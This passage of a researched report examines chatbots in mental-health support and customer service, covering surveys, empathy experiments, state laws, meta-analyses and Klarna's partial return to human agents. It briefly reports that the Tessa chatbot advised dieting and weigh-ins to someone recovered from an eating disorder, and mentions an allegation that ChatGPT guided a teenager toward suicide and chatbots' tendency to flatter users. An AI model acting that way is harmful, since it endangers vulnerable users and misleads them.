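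The promise concerns who provides the support, so it doesn't address objections to monitoring. Under Lifeline's *Privacy Policy* (2026), callers to the crisis line can refuse recording by pressing 1 or telling the counsellor, but people who text or chat cannot. Lifeline keeps records for 16 years if they may count as health information. Its research may involve speech and text analytics, AI tools and trials of "alternative models of care". Software can restrict access to some services based on location or age without a human decision, but a person reviews any restriction for misconduct.

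## People in distress who use chatbots anyway

About half of the respondents to the Lifeline survey said AI would make them less likely to contact the service. Since then, large language models have become available to anyone with a phone, and millions of people have told one about their sadness, anxiety or thoughts of suicide. Most seem to use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no counsellor on duty.

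### How many people do it

In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of older people. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 10% of all adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% use them for companionship.

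Surveys about mental health produce much higher figures. Ueda and colleagues surveyed adults under 50 and found that 35% used generative AI to deal with mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. Much of the gap probably comes from the sample. The team recruited people from a paid online panel and told them the survey was about seeking help with mental health, and 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers also defined "mental health concerns" broadly, to include personal difficulties, so complaining to ChatGPT about a boss could count.

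*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects other estimates, which range from 24% to 47% in general adult samples and from 38% to 49% among people with a past or present mental health condition. Some surveys count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of the users in severe distress. If the first figure held in the US, where about half of adults use chatbots, roughly one US adult in six would have done this.

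The best evidence on young people comes from two surveys by a team based mainly at RAND, a research institute. Both used panels that represent US households and asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry or nervous. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) describes the first survey, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

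| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Had asked a chatbot for such advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Users who did so at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Monthly users as a share of all young people | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Users who found the advice somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The fourth row is the product of the two above it. Many more young people had tried asking a chatbot by the end of the year, but the share who did so regularly had hardly changed. The growth was concentrated among those aged 12 to 17. Use among 18-to-21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, which implies that use in the younger group doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. These comparisons are approximate, because the second survey worded the question slightly differently and the first had only 147 respondents aged 18 or over.

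### Why they turn to a chatbot

McBain and colleagues suggest that low cost, speed and apparent privacy explain the high use of chatbots, and note that 40% of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. A chatbot also answers at any hour and doesn't look shocked. These reasons are plausible, but neither the team's two surveys nor the one by Ueda and colleagues asked people why they used chatbots. The surveys did record information about the users that supports some explanations better than others.

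Ueda and colleagues found no consistent pattern of use by income, although use should be highest among the poor if people mainly used chatbots because they couldn't afford a therapist. In their study, people outside the labour force had only half the odds of using AI for this purpose. People without a close friend to confide in were no more likely to use it. In the November survey of young people, living outside a metropolitan area, where therapists are often scarce, made no significant difference.

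Many users also already have professional help. Of the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, 28% had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the others. Adults currently seeing a professional had about twice the odds of using AI as those who had never seen one, even after adjustment for symptoms. Perhaps they are more used to talking about their problems, or want help between sessions.

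There is better evidence that people turn to chatbots to avoid being judged, though it comes from research on other groups. Greaves and Colucci cite evidence that people who believe they are talking to a computer are less afraid to reveal difficult thoughts. They also cite estimates that about half of those who die by suicide neither seek help directly nor disclose their intentions. In the UK, men make up about a third of crisis service users but three quarters of those who die by suicide. A service that some men find less embarrassing could therefore reach people whom crisis lines miss. In the November survey, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody about it. That fits a wish for privacy, although some may have been embarrassed about asking a chatbot.

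People who use chatbots for support may still prefer to turn to other people. When Ueda and colleagues asked respondents to name up to three sources of support they usually turned to, 60% chose family, 58% friends and 19% generative AI tools. Even people who are unwell seem reluctant to take thoughts of suicide to a chatbot. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) questioned 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety, who were less inclined to take such thoughts to a chatbot than to friends, family or professionals. Those more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to use anonymous online sources and, after adjusting for general willingness to seek help, less inclined to go to friends. These links are tentative because the sample was small.

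Ueda and colleagues classed 99 respondents (5.5%) as heavy users of AI, based on criteria such as spending at least an hour a day on it three or four days a week. People who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI, but had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users.

It is unclear whether AI is drawing these people away from professionals. Of the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had done so less often since starting to use AI, 14% more often and 57% about as often. Half of the heavy users said less often. But among people currently in counselling, 26% had increased their visits and 16% had reduced them. Most of the "less often" answers came from former clients, who would have to give that answer even if they had stopped because they moved or felt better.

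### The young are the heaviest users and the most pessimistic

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*). For loneliness, 39% said they do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. Around three in ten were unsure about each.

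Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, but 49% of them thought chatbots hurt lonely people and only 23% thought they help. In the RAND surveys, over 90% of young users found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

The two results are compatible. Four in five adults under 30 don't use chatbots this way, so Pew's figures mostly reflect the views of non-users. They may picture a lonely person who has given up on friends, while a user may remember ChatGPT calming her before an exam. Both groups could also be right if chatbots comfort people in the moment but isolate them over time. McBain and colleagues add that ratings of helpfulness may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong.

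### What OpenAI reports about suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often distress appears in ChatGPT conversations. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so the first group is about 1.2 million people.

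Lifeline, by comparison, received nearly a million calls in a whole year. Lifeline serves one country and ChatGPT serves the world, so we can't conclude from these numbers that people in crisis choose ChatGPT over a crisis line. A remark to a chatbot is also not necessarily a request for help. But a great many people evidently type such things to a chatbot, whatever preference they would state in a survey.

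OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because software that looks for rare events makes many mistakes. Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose that 0.125% of users really express suicidal intent, and that the software finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everybody else. It then flags:

0.8 × 0.125% + 0.05% = 0.15%

A third of the people it flags would be false alarms, and it would still miss a fifth of the real cases. The 0.15% also covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who only hint at suicide.

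The company also reported that its newest version of GPT-5 handled such conversations better. On difficult examples about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from it than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of its answers met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these figures don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, and clinicians who judged the same answer agreed only 71–77% of the time.

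### Experiments on AI empathy

Outside raters often prefer a language model's sympathy to a person's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 online participants. Each participant read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, along with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5 and said which was better.

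In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online writers. Participants rated the AI's replies 4.08 on average and the human replies 3.50 (d = 0.73), but they didn't know which were which.

The third experiment compared the AI's replies with those of five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who had trained to answer crisis calls. Participants chose the AI's reply 74% of the time when the replies were unlabelled and 62% when labels showed the source. The labels cut the AI's lead in compassion from 0.83 points to 0.38. In the last experiment, where every reply had a true label, participants also found the AI more understanding, validating and caring, with the largest gap in caring.

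This is weaker evidence about crisis lines than it sounds. The volunteers normally talk on the phone, but here they wrote a single message about an invented situation, which was a happy one half the time. Their replies did no better than those of the selected amateurs, so the format may have given them little chance to use their training. A counsellor also has to notice danger, ask about it and respond to the answer, which a rating of one message doesn't measure. Most importantly, the raters were reading about someone else's troubles rather than seeking help with their own.

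Other researchers have asked the people who received the sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each of them a reply from a person or an AI, labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarises the results. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but people rated any reply lower if they believed an AI had written it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that when the labels were true, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by a person or an AI.

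Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label alone. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to a person. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written it. The effect weakened if they suspected that the human had used AI. Labels on medical advice had a similar but small effect.

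Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. Wenger and colleagues studied that choice by giving participants two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first two studies, participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father and finding that he has died, and picked a deck each time. They then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

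Participants chose the human 57.1% of the time in the first study, with 152 people, and 57.8% in the second, with 196. Yet they rated the AI's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them. They may have been right about the effort, since five student research assistants wrote the human replies, 40 each. A third study, with 195 people, used better human replies, some from crisis responders. The AI's lead in ratings shrank to about 0.2 points, and participants chose the human 62.1% of the time.

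People had up to 20 chances to notice that they liked the AI's replies better, but on average they still leaned towards the human. Perhaps they value having a person think about them, which ratings of the text wouldn't capture. The preference was mild, though. In the first study, a quarter of the participants chose the AI more often than not, and choosing a human took no more than picking a card. Participants also rated only replies from the source they had chosen for that situation, so the ratings don't show how much someone who wanted a human would have liked the AI's reply.

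In a fourth study, Wenger and colleagues asked 148 people to write about six situations in their own lives and say who should respond to each. Participants knew that two of the replies would be real. The researchers collected these from ChatGPT and other online participants and returned them within about a day.

| Study | Whose situation | Who judged the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | A stranger's | Outside raters | AI rated higher, with or without labels |
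| Yin and colleagues | Their own | The people who received them | AI text rated higher, AI label lower |
| Rubin and colleagues | Their own | The people who received them | AI text rated higher under a human label |
| Wenger and colleagues, first three studies | An imagined one | The people who chose the source | Human chosen more often, AI rated higher |

None of these studies recruited people in crisis. Participants who described a hard week at work to researchers are more like the people who confide in ChatGPT than outside raters are, but they are still very different from someone who texts a crisis line at night.

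### Koko: a machine's words from a peer

In 2023, two services tested AI on people who had come for help. On one of them, Koko, people describe a problem anonymously online and other users write back. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which the users writing back could send, edit or ignore.

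According to Morris, the roughly 30,000 AI-assisted messages got higher ratings than those people wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature quickly. Morris said that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt empty.

Morris's account closely matches the label experiments, but it is a founder's impression, not the result of a controlled trial. It also caused an outcry, because many readers took it to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their consent. Morris replied that nobody had unknowingly chatted with GPT-3, and that the messages carried a note saying the writer had collaborated with a bot. Some recipients may have missed the note, as some readers of medical advice missed its label.

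### Tessa: advice that could hurt

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline staffed by a few employees and many volunteers. In spring 2023, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, NEDA announced that it would close the helpline. It continued to offer Tessa, a chatbot that guided people through a programme to prevent eating disorders. NEDA said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, but staff and much of the press saw it as one.

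At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published her conversation with Tessa, in which the chatbot recommended dieting and regular weigh-ins. Both can cause a relapse in someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down within days.

Tessa had started as a scripted program. Its designers, who included researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, had tested that version in a randomised trial with about 700 women at high risk. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among the women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list. The company that operated Tessa later added generative AI, so it could give answers the researchers had never written or tested. Good results for one version of a chatbot are therefore weak evidence about the next, a problem that also affects any study of ChatGPT.

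The objections to Koko and Tessa are different. People rated Koko's messages highly and, by Morris's account, liked them less once they learned where they came from, but nobody showed that the messages did harm. Tessa's advice was dangerous whether or not users liked it. Some people with an eating disorder want to be told to lose weight, so a user who welcomed the advice would have been in more danger than one who doubted it.

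### Two grounds for restricting AI

Legislators could restrict AI in mental health because people don't want it or because it may harm them, and the two reasons call for different rules.

If the problem is that people don't want to talk to a machine, they need to know when they are talking to one and be able to reach a human instead. People who dislike AI could then decline it, so a ban would add little for them, and it would take AI away from those who have chosen it. The evidence on preferences supports disclosure and access to a human better than it supports a ban, since the surveys that find a strong preference for professionals also find a large minority using AI.

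If the objection to chatbots is that they can harm people in distress, users' consent doesn't answer it. Lay readers in experiments by Shekar and colleagues could not tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones, and someone in despair is unlikely to judge better. Heavy users of AI for mental health are more likely than others to have thought about suicide. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life.

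But judging whether chatbots harm people in distress requires evidence about what would have happened without them, and that evidence is mixed. Greaves and Colucci cite studies in which conversational AI became less reliable as cases became more severe, and others that found it unsuitable for assessing suicide risk. They also cite Limbic, an AI tool that supports therapy patients in England's National Health Service. Its users stayed in treatment more often and improved more than patients with standard care. However, Limbic works alongside a therapist, and most people who type to ChatGPT at night don't have a therapist with them. Some of them could turn to a crisis line or a friend instead, while others have nobody.

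### Illinois and California

Illinois restricted AI therapy mainly to prevent harm. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, if clients consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions or mental states. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

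The ban on detecting emotions would apparently prevent a licensed therapist in Illinois from using the distress-measuring software that Lifeline described, even if a client asked for it.

The Illinois law restricts products that call themselves therapy. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a service like Koko, or a general chatbot whose maker doesn't advertise it as a therapist. Most people who take their troubles to a chatbot use products that don't call themselves therapy.

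California's SB 243 covers more of those products. It became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and its duties have applied since January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service.

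Some of its rules protect choice. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is AI. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

Other rules address harm, and they apply no matter how much the user likes the chatbot. Operators of companion chatbots must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

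Unlike Illinois, California lets people keep confiding in chatbots and tries to make the chatbots safer. But a referral to a crisis line only helps if the person follows it. Some users chose a chatbot because they didn't want to talk to a stranger or feared that a crisis line would call the police, and giving them a phone number addresses neither concern. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they have made, but the reports won't show how many people called.

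## What the pooled experiments show

Experiments on chatbots and medical AI disagree about how much people mind a machine, and in some of them people prefer it. A meta-analysis combines such results. Researchers search for every experiment on a question, convert each result into an effect size such as Cohen's d, and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a study of 100 people found d = −0.4 and a study of 400 found −0.1, where a minus sign means that the AI did worse than the human. Weighted by the number of participants, the average is:

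(100 × −0.4 + 400 × −0.1) / 500 = −0.16

Researchers use more elaborate models because the true effect may differ between studies. For example, people may not mind an algorithm that picks films but object to one that sentences criminals. Researchers therefore also estimate how much the effect varies.

### A small average and a wide spread

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average effect was d = −0.21, with the negative sign indicating a preference against AI. If ratings of the AI and the human follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly drawn rating of the AI is higher than a randomly drawn rating of the human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

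The individual effects ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, according to the team's results tables, *Descriptive Statistics*. Once the model allows for chance, the true effects still have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve too, the AI would come out ahead in about a third of all comparisons. These are some of the features that went with stronger or weaker resistance:

| Feature | Average d |
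|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Robots −0.83, algorithms −0.24, AI assistants −0.22 |
| Field | Transport −0.80, law and public safety −0.45, social welfare −0.40, finance −0.26, health care −0.19, business operations −0.12 |
| Human alternative | Expert −0.27, non-expert 0.01 |
| AI's performance | Worse than the human's −0.53, equal −0.23, better −0.11 |
| AI's independence | Extensive −0.28, limited −0.05 |
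| What participants judged | Both AI and human −0.38, only one of them −0.19 |

The figures for robots and transport come from only 13 and 7 effect sizes, respectively. The contrast between experts and non-experts is better supported, and it helps explain why Logg and colleagues found people so willing to take an algorithm's advice, since the human adviser in most of their experiments was an anonymous stranger. Resistance was twice as strong when participants judged the AI and the human side by side, as respondents do in most polls.

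The result for health care is close to the overall average, so patients don't seem unusually resistant to AI. When the AI performed as well as the human, it still scored 0.23 lower, similar to the penalty for being a machine in the 2019 medical experiments. When the AI performed better, the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

The experiments give less support to two popular explanations for the resistance, that people object to AI doing subjective tasks and that they think it misses what is unique about them. The pooled effect was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones. It was −0.13 for AI that could recognise what was unique about a person and −0.24 for AI that could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela nevertheless says that any AI that signals it can recognise a person's uniqueness will get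 a better response.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that resistance shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their tables support this only weakly. Resistance was somewhat lower when participants had money at stake (−0.16, against −0.22) or when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23). However, it was slightly higher in the field than elsewhere (−0.25, against −0.21), and higher with pictures or other rich material than with text alone. None of the four differences was significant, though the features might show a clearer pattern in combination.

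### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain the variation with their Capability–Personalization Framework. It predicts that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment.

A meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, tested whether people prefer AI when it is more capable than a human and personal treatment is unnecessary. Coders rated 93 kinds of decision on both conditions. Where they thought both held, people preferred the AI by 0.27 standard deviations. For the other decisions, people preferred the human by 0.50. A randomly drawn rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human 58% of the time in the first group and 36% in the second. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains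 but not others* gives sales forecasts and estimating the age of a painting as tasks for which people prefer AI. Recommending films is a task that AI does well but that people consider personal.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that, with eight outliers removed, d was −0.43 for tasks that met only the capability condition, −0.47 for tasks that met only the other condition, and −0.36 for tasks that met neither. Aversion to AI was therefore no stronger when a task failed both conditions than when it failed one. The theory separates the cases in which people like AI from the rest, but it doesn't identify where they dislike it most.

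Here is where the scheme would put three familiar cases:

| Case | AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment wanted? | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a duplicate $40 charge | Probably | No | AI |
| Screening a mole for skin cancer | Yes, if its record is better | Yes | Human |
| A call to a crisis line | No | Yes | Human |

The billing prediction looks wrong, since billing disputes drew the largest majority for humans in SurveyMonkey's poll. Qin and colleagues could fairly reply that customers don't consider a company's chatbot more capable than its staff, since chatbots had resolved fewer than half of requests in the survey by Kagan and colleagues. But then the prediction depends on how a coder describes the task, because the customer wants both to find a duplicate charge, which belongs with the sales forecasts, and to get a refund out of the phone company, which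 does not.

For skin cancer, the scheme predicts resistance however much more accurate the AI is, because the patient wants personal treatment. This resembles the non-compensatory view of medical AI that Longoni and colleagues denied holding in their dispute with Pezzo and Beckstead. In their 2019 experiment on skin cancer screening, participants clearly preferred the computer when its record was much better than the human's.

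The scheme correctly predicts that people prefer a human for a crisis call, but it underestimates how strongly. Respondents in the survey by Ueda and colleagues preferred a professional for suicidal thoughts by 1.36 standard deviations, more than three times the average for tasks that fail both conditions. None of the article titles in the supplement mentions a crisis line, so applying the scheme to crisis calls goes far beyond its evidence.

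The strong emotion in a crisis call may not be what puts people off AI. Thirteen coders rated how much each decision involved emotions. When AI seemed capable, people were roughly neutral between AI and a human, whether the decision was emotional (0.18) or not (0.07). When AI seemed less capable, they preferred the human by about half a standard deviation for both kinds of decision.

The scheme also leaves out embarrassment. Shoppers buying diarrhoea medicine preferred a chatbot, although it was presumably no more capable than a pharmacist. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that the team doesn't claim capability and personalisation are the only things that matter.

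*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with 1,191 effect sizes on customer service. When a task could embarrass customers or hurt their self-esteem, they saw automated agents as no less competent than human ones, and the differences in warmth and humanlikeness mostly shrank. When bystanders were present, the differences mostly grew. A patient might therefore be more willing to describe a rash to a chatbot at home than to one in a waiting room. The differences also mostly shrank for tasks that an agent could do badly, such as financial advice. That is hard to reconcile with Castelo and colleagues' finding that people are warier of algorithms when more is at stake.

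### Where the reviews agree

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found an average d of −0.15, close to Zehnle and colleagues' average. It also estimated the effect of each feature on d while holding the others constant. The estimate was 0.48 higher for AI that people considered more capable than a human, though only 21 effect sizes fell into that group. It was 0.34 lower for AI that acted on its own than for AI that only advised, and 0.23 lower for tasks involving sensitive personal data, such as medical records.

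General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT scored 0.28 higher than specialist AI. That fits the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, in which people found an "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT. Calling a hospital's chatbot a specialist may not win patients' trust.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 943 effect sizes from 327 studies, with about 282,000 respondents, on how customers respond to machines that serve them or sell to them. Customers were sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but chose them and bought from them about as readily as from human staff. The sales calls studied by Luo and colleagues, in which disclosing that the caller was a chatbot prevented most purchases, are therefore unusual. Even so, Roschk advises keeping people wherever empathy, spontaneity and awareness of the situation matter most, according to Aalborg University,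 where he works.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) compared one-to-one interactions with a human and with an artificial agent that did the task equally well. People found the agents less competent (−0.46) and less likeable (−0.35). But they were about as satisfied with the interaction, disclosed about as much about themselves, and were as willing to interact again. They trusted the agents slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

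This review also supports the idea that realism matters, and does so more convincingly than the tables from Zehnle and colleagues. In five studies that asked people to imagine the interaction, they rated the agent 0.71 lower than a human on qualities such as rapport and empathy. In twelve studies where the interaction took place, they rated it 0.08 higher. However, in eight of those twelve, a researcher secretly operated the agent. Those eight studies therefore show the effect of believing that the other party is a machine, but provide little evidence of how well real chatbots converse.

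In all four reviews with an overall comparison, people judge machines somewhat more harshly than humans, but in two of them the gap mostly disappears when the studies measure behavior or satisfaction. Both Zehnle and colleagues and Li and colleagues find that people accept AI more easily when it leaves the decision to a person. That supports the hospitals and crisis lines that keep a human in charge, but it doesn't settle whether using AI makes a doctor less appealing to patients.

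The reviews contradict each other on other points. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest resistance to robots, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than algorithms. After adjusting for other features, Li and colleagues found lower acceptance in behaviour than in attitudes, whereas Gelbrich and colleagues found that machines caught up with humans in behaviour. The categories differ, because Li and colleagues count the intention to use AI as behaviour, and people can state an intention without acting on it. Gelbrich and colleagues add that a feature that helps one kind of machine can hurt another, so a finding about robots may not apply to chatbots.

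### Weaknesses in the evidence

Qin and colleagues' theory is about what people perceive, but coders rated capability and personalisation, not the people in the experiments. Because the articles go back to 2000, a coder may credit AI with abilities that a participant twenty years ago would have doubted. Coders may also rate AI as less capable in roles where they dislike it, so the ratings would partly measure the preference they are meant to explain. In the theory's favour, people still preferred AI in the predicted group when the researchers changed the cut-off between high and low ratings (an effect of 0.20) or dropped the weaker studies (0.23).

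Very few of the experiments involved a large language model. The newest article that Qin and colleagues included is from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the data used by Zehnle and colleagues and by Gelbrich and colleagues end in 2023. Zehnle and colleagues have set up a "living" version of their review, where other researchers can submit new results.

The pooled experiments also include few real choices. Only 21 of the 440 effect sizes in Zehnle and colleagues' review come from field settings, and only 7 of the 287 in Li and colleagues' come from real-world use. The averages are precise, but they mostly measure how people respond to vignettes.

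Publication bias is harder to judge. It arises when striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones, which makes the average effect too large. Li and colleagues found little sign of it, but they included only work from journals and conferences in the top half of their fields. Qin and colleagues, who also included unpublished work, found that published studies of personal tasks were more favourable to AI than unpublished ones by 0.82 when AI seemed capable of the task, and less favourable by 0.83 when it seemed less capable. Both gaps are larger than the average effects for those tasks.

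The agreement between the reviews is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because their searches covered much the same literature and Miederer and colleagues built on Gelbrich and colleagues' dataset.

### Is resistance falling?

In the experiments, the preference for humans over AI has weakened. Zehnle and colleagues' average effect was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published since 2020. The average before 2010 was −0.33, so the decline wasn't steady, but that figure rests on only 14 effect sizes. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year after adjusting for the kind of AI, task and participants. At that rate, their average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years.

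The adjustment matters because later experiments may have studied different things. If researchers moved from court rulings to film recommendations, the average would improve even if nobody's attitude had changed. Both reviews also date results by publication, which can come years after the experiment. Esade's article says that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but a comparison that groups everything from 2020 onwards can't show that.

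The decline was also uneven. In studies since 2020, people have judged AI to be about as competent as humans (0.02), but they still feel less positive about it (−0.17) and are less inclined to use it (−0.19). Better technology may have removed much of the doubt about AI's ability but not the dislike of dealing with a machine. That would help explain why the preference for humans in customer service polls held steady or rose slightly in 2025 and 2026, although the experiments mostly don't cover those years.

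## Klarna and other companies that returned to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, started recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, but it kept its chatbot, which went on to do more of the work. The company has become the standard example of the trouble that businesses should expect from replacing human agents with chatbots if customers dislike chatbots as much as polls suggest.

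### What Klarna announced in 2024

In February 2024, Klarna (2024) reported that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their problems in less than 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year. Customers could still choose a human agent.

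Customers probably spent some of the 11 minutes waiting for replies. If human agents had given each of the 2.3 million conversations 11 minutes of undivided attention, they would have worked about 420,000 hours that month, or 600 hours for each of the 700 agents. A full-time agent works about 160 hours a month, so the agents must have handled several chats at once.

The equal satisfaction scores don't show that the assistant could do the agents' job. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, later said that AI often handles basic tasks such as checking a payment better than people do, but that customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled agent. If the assistant gets most of the easy questions and the agents most of the hard ones, their average scores can match even if each would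 do worse with the other's customers. Siemiatkowski also admitted that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been the best, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing poor self-service.

The 2.3 million conversations may include some that the assistant passed on to a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024 and called it "basically" a filter, found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and quickly sent him to human support.

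### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human if they wanted one. Klarna's 2024 announcement had already offered customers a human agent, so the change was more in how much Klarna would spend on those agents than in its policy. Some legislators would like to require companies to offer customers a human.

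Klarna's hiring started with a very small pilot. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the pilot had two freelance agents at the time, who could choose their own hours. Outside the pilot, the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson called it "very much still AI-first". CX Dive (2025) adds that the AI assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, and that Klarna hoped the new agents would eventually replace the thousands of workers it paid through outsourcing firms.

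Siemiatkowski expects customer service to split into two tiers. He said at a London event, reported by ITPro, that human service would always be "a VIP thing". By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers to answer other customers' questions part-time from home, according to *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026). Siemiatkowski said satisfaction scores were "through the roof", but the article contains no figures.

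Meanwhile, Klarna's estimates of the assistant's work kept rising:

| When Klarna gave the figure | Work done, in full-time agents | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| First month, February 2024 | 700 | $40 million, expected for 2024 |
| Share-sale filing, for 2024 | More than 800 | $39 million |
| Results for the third quarter of 2025 | 853 | $60 million |

The Information, which reported the figure in the filing, called the savings "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so much about AI. CX Dive (2025) points out that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year. But Klarna had 32% more active users, so its spending per user fell by about 10% (1.19 / 1.32 = 0.90). That is consistent with real savings from AI, but doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

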